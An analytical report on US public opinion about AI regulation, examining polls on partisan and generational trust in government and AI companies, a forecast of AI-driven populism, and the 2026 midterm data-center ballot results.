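Young adults are also growing more concerned about AI itself, and many fear for jobs, McClain and Park (2026) report in Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. In a Gallup and Bentley University poll, nearly half of people aged 18–29 said AI does more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten adults overall, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. In March, a Quinnipiac University poll found that Generation Z, whose oldest members are in their late twenties, was the most pessimistic generation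 about AI and jobs.

In YouGov's May poll, young adults were more likely than older people to worry that AI would replace jobs they depend on, but also more likely to believe that it would create economic gains for everyone. That mixture may be one reason they don't support regulation more than older people do. Doubt about the government is unlikely to explain it, because CBS News found that majorities in all age groups expected government policy to fail to ensure appropriate use of AI.

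### Education

The most relevant survey on party differences is the University of Massachusetts Amherst's April 2025 poll, in which 58% of Americans agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI, including 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Eichen and colleagues then controlled for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age, in effect comparing Democrats and Republicans who are alike in those respects, and found that party no longer had a significant effect. Very few surveys report views on AI regulation by education, and Eichen and colleagues used it only as a control, without giving figures for graduates and non-graduates.

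The analysis suggests that party membership adds little once one knows how liberal or conservative someone is. But most Democrats are more liberal than most Republicans, so comparing people with the same ideology removes much of what separates the parties. The 12-point difference between actual Democrats and Republicans remains, and that is the difference that matters to a politician counting votes. The poll also came before most of the widening between the parties in 2025 and 2026.

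Other evidence on education is indirect. Navigator Research found that college graduates, white-collar workers and people in households earning more than $100,000 a year viewed AI more favorably than other Americans. They might therefore want less regulation. In the spring survey reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 83% of people who expected AI's impact to be very negative said the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. That 40-point gap is much larger than the gap between the parties, though only 84 people were in the most optimistic group.

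But people who view AI favorably aren't always less concerned about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy AI users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of non-users, yet the two groups opposed local data centers at almost the same rate (60% and 64%). In Navigator's October poll, frequent users were only 4 points less likely than the public as a whole to want more regulation. The published figures don't show whether college graduates are more like the optimists or the frequent users.

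## Whom do Americans trust to manage AI, and could distrust unite them?

Most Americans trust neither AI companies nor the federal government to manage AI well. Republicans trusted the government less than Democrats did on this when Joe Biden was president, and Democrats trust it less under Donald Trump. The parties once distrusted the companies almost equally, but that distrust has also become more partisan. This complicates Young's forecast of AI populism, which depends on voters in both parties being angry at the same targets.

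About two-thirds of Americans want the government to regulate AI, and about two-thirds have little confidence that it can do so effectively, so at least a third must hold both views. The two views are compatible, since these people may think that a poor regulator is better than none, or that the government could regulate AI well but won't.

### What Ipsos found in 2023

Ipsos surveyed 1,023 adults from KnowledgePanel on June 16–18, 2023. *Few Americans trust the companies developing AI systems to do so responsibly* (Ipsos, 2023), by Mendez and two colleagues other than Young, reports that 83% did not trust the companies and 15% did. Distrust was similar in both parties, at 86% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats.

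Republicans and Democrats differed much more over whether to trust the government to regulate AI. Overall, 72% did not trust it. The share was 88% among Republicans and 53% among Democrats, a 35-point gap that is about four times its margin of error.

Ipsos also asked whether companies that profit from AI should pay for job creation and training for people who could lose their jobs to it. Overall, 63% agreed, including 74% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans. Support was higher among people with a high school diploma or less (68%) than among college graduates (58%). If each of those education groups had about 350 people, the margin of error for the 10-point difference was around 8 points, so the difference is probably real but could be very small.

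Despite their distrust, people disagreed on who should fix AI's problems. For preventing AI-generated misinformation, 28% considered the government most responsible and 26% chose companies. For preventing discrimination, 26% chose the government and 28% chose companies.

### Did trust change sides with the presidency?

The Pew Research Center asked about confidence in the government and in companies in 2024, under Biden, and again under Trump, when it surveyed 5,119 adults on February 17–23 (Pew Research Center, 2026). *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* gives the share with little or no confidence in each. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of that party.

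| Little or no confidence in | Year | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

The party out of power was more doubtful about the government, by 16 points in 2024 and 13 in 2026. That reversal is too large to be plausibly due to chance in surveys of this size. But Democratic doubt rose by 20 points while Republican doubt fell by only 9, and most Republicans still lacked confidence in a government led by their own president. Trust therefore depends partly on who governs, but both parties share some scepticism whoever is in power.

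The reversal also happened quickly. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 3,605 adults from March 24–30, 2025, about two months after Trump took office. Overall, 44% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. Republicans were already more likely than Democrats to trust it, 54% to 36%. The White House had not yet published its AI Action Plan, so Democrats were probably reacting to the new president more than to a detailed AI policy.

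In the same survey, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, a larger share than trusted the United States to do so. Only a third of Republicans trusted the EU.

Democrats were growing more worried about AI before Trump returned to office, so the change of president does not fully explain their loss of confidence. Anderson and Bishop show that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. Among Republicans, it fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025. Democrats may have lost some confidence because they believe AI has become harder to manage.

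The change in attitudes to companies matters more for Young's argument. The national figure stayed at 59% because Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions, widening the gap between them from 1 point to 12, even though the companies' ownership had not changed. The Washington Times (2026) describes a similar pattern in a May survey of corporate reputations, in which 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats felt more positive about AI than a year earlier. The newspaper links the shift to the administration's support for deregulation and faster AI development. If voters see AI companies as allies of the president, their opinion of him will probably affect their opinion of the companies.

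Other polls confirm that distrust is widespread but don't show that it is rising. In May 2026, CBS News and YouGov asked 2,064 adults whether government policy would make sure people use AI in appropriate ways. Two-thirds thought it certainly or probably would not. Most Democrats and independents held that view, while Republicans were divided. Majorities at every education level had the same doubts.

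Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, using an earlier Ipsos AI Monitor, found that 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. That was the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and Singapore's share was 81%. Pew's figure for Americans was higher, at 44%, perhaps because Pew asked about "the U.S." alongside the EU and China. Respondents may have been comparing their country with others rather than judging their politicians.

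### Would people trust anyone else?

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), of the policy research organisation RAND, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 for *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. They first asked how important it was for a responsible entity to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a ten-point scale, 78% gave a rating of at least 6, and 48% gave the maximum.

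The next question was whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. The choices were the US government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, a foreign government, no oversight, or none of the above. "None of the above" was the most common answer. More than half of those who chose another option picked one of the two partnerships. Navigator Research found that Americans trust independent experts most, which also suggests that they don't want to leave either politicians or companies in sole charge.

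Sargent and colleagues then estimated how people's other views related to their choice. For each extra point of importance people gave to monitoring, their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" were about 23% higher. Their odds of choosing the US government were about 12% higher, and their odds of choosing private firms were about 9% lower. People who wanted close monitoring were therefore less inclined to leave AI to the industry, but they did not all choose the US government instead.

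It is unclear what people meant by "none of the above." Sargent and colleagues treat it as having no opinion, which fits with their finding that people who chose it tended to care less about American leadership in AI. But someone who trusts none of the listed institutions would naturally choose it too. Another weakness of the question is that operating an AI system is different from regulating it. Someone could want a company to run a model and a federal agency to inspect it. And since the analysis did not include party, it can't show whether the preference for partnerships is bipartisan.

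### Which party do voters trust on AI?

In the spring, Young and Mendez wrote for Ipsos that neither party had a significant advantage on AI. They asked which would be first "to win the country's trust".

*Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that 42% of voters in a September *New York Times*/Siena poll trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error. AI was still the Republicans' best issue in the poll. Democrats led on every other issue, including the economy by 7 points and the cost of living by 8. A week later, Rasmussen Reports described AI as an issue that favours Democrats. Young and Mendez's claim that neither party has a clear advantage was still true.

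The parties tied nationally, but the results differed widely by age and sex. Republicans trailed by 32 points among voters aged 18–29 but led by 15 among those aged 45–64. They led by 14 among men and trailed by 6 among women.

Only 18% of voters in the September poll did not pick a party, whereas at least half of each party's supporters had been unsure in the Ipsos poll that Young and Mendez cited. Some people may have made up their minds over the summer, when AI was often in the news. But it is at least as likely that the Ipsos poll made it easier to answer "don't know", and that many uncertain voters will choose their own party when a pollster presses them. If so, their uncertainty about AI offers little protection against polarisation, because they still know which party they usually support.

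Neither party had made it easy for voters to choose between them on AI. Rothschild describes Trump as favouring rapid AI development, other Republicans as more nuanced, and Democrats as convinced the issue was urgent but lacking a common plan.

### Why Young thinks the distrust runs deep

Young and Mendez write for Ipsos that many Americans can't imagine life without technology, and they don't trace AI's "weak social pillars" to a general dislike of it. But to someone who already believes that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful", AI looks like another example of this, because a few very rich companies own it and it might replace workers.

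The CBS News poll offers some support for this. Large majorities thought AI companies encouraged people to use AI because the companies wanted to gain power and replace human workers. Smaller majorities also thought the companies wanted to advance science and medicine or make everyday tasks simpler. Most Americans seem to suspect the companies' motives without thinking they are all bad.

International comparisons also fit this account, but they can't show that distrust causes pessimism. Americans stand out both for distrusting their government on AI and for expecting economic damage from AI. They might expect to lose more from AI for other reasons, and then distrust the government because it hasn't protected them.

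If Young is right, companies can't fix their reputation just by releasing better products, because the public's complaint is partly about who benefits. In a talk listed in Ipsos' *Political Perspectives*, Young discussed how politicians and business leaders could earn public trust on AI.

### From distrust to AI populism

Young and Mendez's forecast for Ipsos can be broken into five steps:

1. Many Americans distrust elites and believe the economy is rigged. Pollsters have measured this.
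2. Many also fear for jobs and suspect the motives of AI companies. Pollsters have measured this too.
3. AI causes heavy job losses, and people blame a handful of large companies. This is a prediction.
4. Voters in both parties look to the government for protection. This is a prediction about how people would react to the third step.
5. Politicians turn the anger into a political movement. This is also a prediction, though some populist lawmakers have made a start.

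Current polls offer some support for the fourth step. Most Americans want the government to prevent job losses from AI, and the parties did not clearly differ on that aim. Protecting jobs may therefore be a better basis for a cross-party movement than preventing discrimination or environmental harm.

But this step also contains the biggest tension in the argument, because Young and Mendez expect Americans to seek help from a government that most of them don't trust to regulate AI. Populist voters could resolve this by demanding new leaders rather than regulation. They might elect an outsider who promises to punish AI companies but has no interest in building a competent agency to regulate them.

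Job losses might not affect both parties equally either. Democrats already worry more than Republicans about AI taking a job in their household. If the first large layoffs hit mostly Democratic cities or occupations, some Republicans might see the layoffs as another group's problem.

### Would shared anger produce a shared policy?

People can distrust the same institution for opposite reasons. A Democrat who lacks confidence in the government to regulate AI may fear officials will give companies whatever they want. A Republican may fear officials will abuse their power, for example by building political bias into AI tests. Both would tell Pew they lack confidence, but giving a federal agency more power might satisfy the Democrat and alarm the Republican.

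Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser who worked on Democratic campaigns in 2026, describes voters who were angry less at anything specific about AI than at feeling that the world was speeding up and slipping out of their control (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Asked how policymakers could address workers' fears, he said there was no "robust policy response" yet. He suggested training and possible rules on AI-related layoffs, but said officials would struggle to tell when automation had caused a job loss.

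Some policies, such as making companies pay for retraining, could still unite people who distrust both companies and the government. In the 2023 Ipsos poll, 59% of Republicans supported that policy, which is above half by more than the margin of error. People can also agree to stop something without agreeing on what should replace it. Neighbours can vote together against a data center even if they disagree about federal licences for AI models or whether AI is dangerous.

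Polarisation is a more serious threat to the forecast. Issues often divide voters once party leaders take clear sides, and Young and Mendez acknowledge in their first Ipsos article that some partisan disagreements over AI could emerge. Early signs may include the growing split over AI companies and the gap YouGov found in views of how serious AI's risks are. A Democratic campaign against AI companies might push Republicans to defend them more, particularly if the companies remain close to a Republican president.

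Young's best defense is that all these polls were taken before any mass job losses. People rely most on their party's leaders when they have little experience of an issue themselves. Those who have just lost a job to AI have direct experience, and may care less about what the leaders think. The fight over data centers is the closest test so far, because it concerns something people can see in their own neighborhoods.

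### What happened in the November 2026 midterms?

Opponents of data center development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers in November, according to Mills. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement covering data centers and other developments. Few voters, however, chose candidates mainly because of AI.

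Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said in the same *Newsweek* discussion that there was little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions. This is the strongest sign yet that opposition can cross party lines and change policy. But votes were held only where someone had put a measure on the ballot, so they overrepresent communities where data centers were already controversial. Many voters were also worried about electricity bills and water, which would matter even if the buildings had nothing to do with AI.

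AI had much less influence on which candidate people chose. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said in that discussion that AI came last among the reasons people gave for their vote, at 1%. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. Yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters.

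These results can all be right, because a question that allows only one answer records only a voter's top concern, while voters who rate each issue separately can call several of them major. People can also give AI a low priority and still be unhappy with it. Two weeks before the election, Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reported a poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos in which 57% considered AI bad for society and 42% good.

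The CBS News exit polls also show that shared opposition to data centers did little to weaken party loyalty. Most self-identified Republicans opposed having a new data center in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats, and CBS News concluded that the opposition benefited that party. But Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centers, so some of this pattern would exist even if the issue changed no votes.

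Politicians in both parties responded. Mamo noted that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so the change in position wasn't enough to decide a race. Buchanan reported that when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. The question was worded as if a crackdown were warranted, but the answers fit Young and Mendez's idea that AI is joining a list of older corporate targets.

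In late August, Young and Mendez wrote in Ipsos' *Level-setting the midterms heading into Labor Day* (2026) that the cost of living would define the midterms, and none of their five charts was about AI. After Democrats won both houses of Congress, Ipsos' *9 questions companies should be asking after the midterms* (2026) explained that midterms usually go badly for the party in power and that voters thought Republicans were handling the economy poorly. In October, 37% of Americans trusted Democrats more on the economy and 28% trusted Republicans more. The parties had been level in July.

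The forecast of AI populism depends on job losses that had not yet happened, so the importance of the economy to voters does not count against it. If AI does put many people out of work, voters may well name jobs or the economy as their main concern, and a poll that lists AI as a separate issue could miss much of AI's effect on the election.
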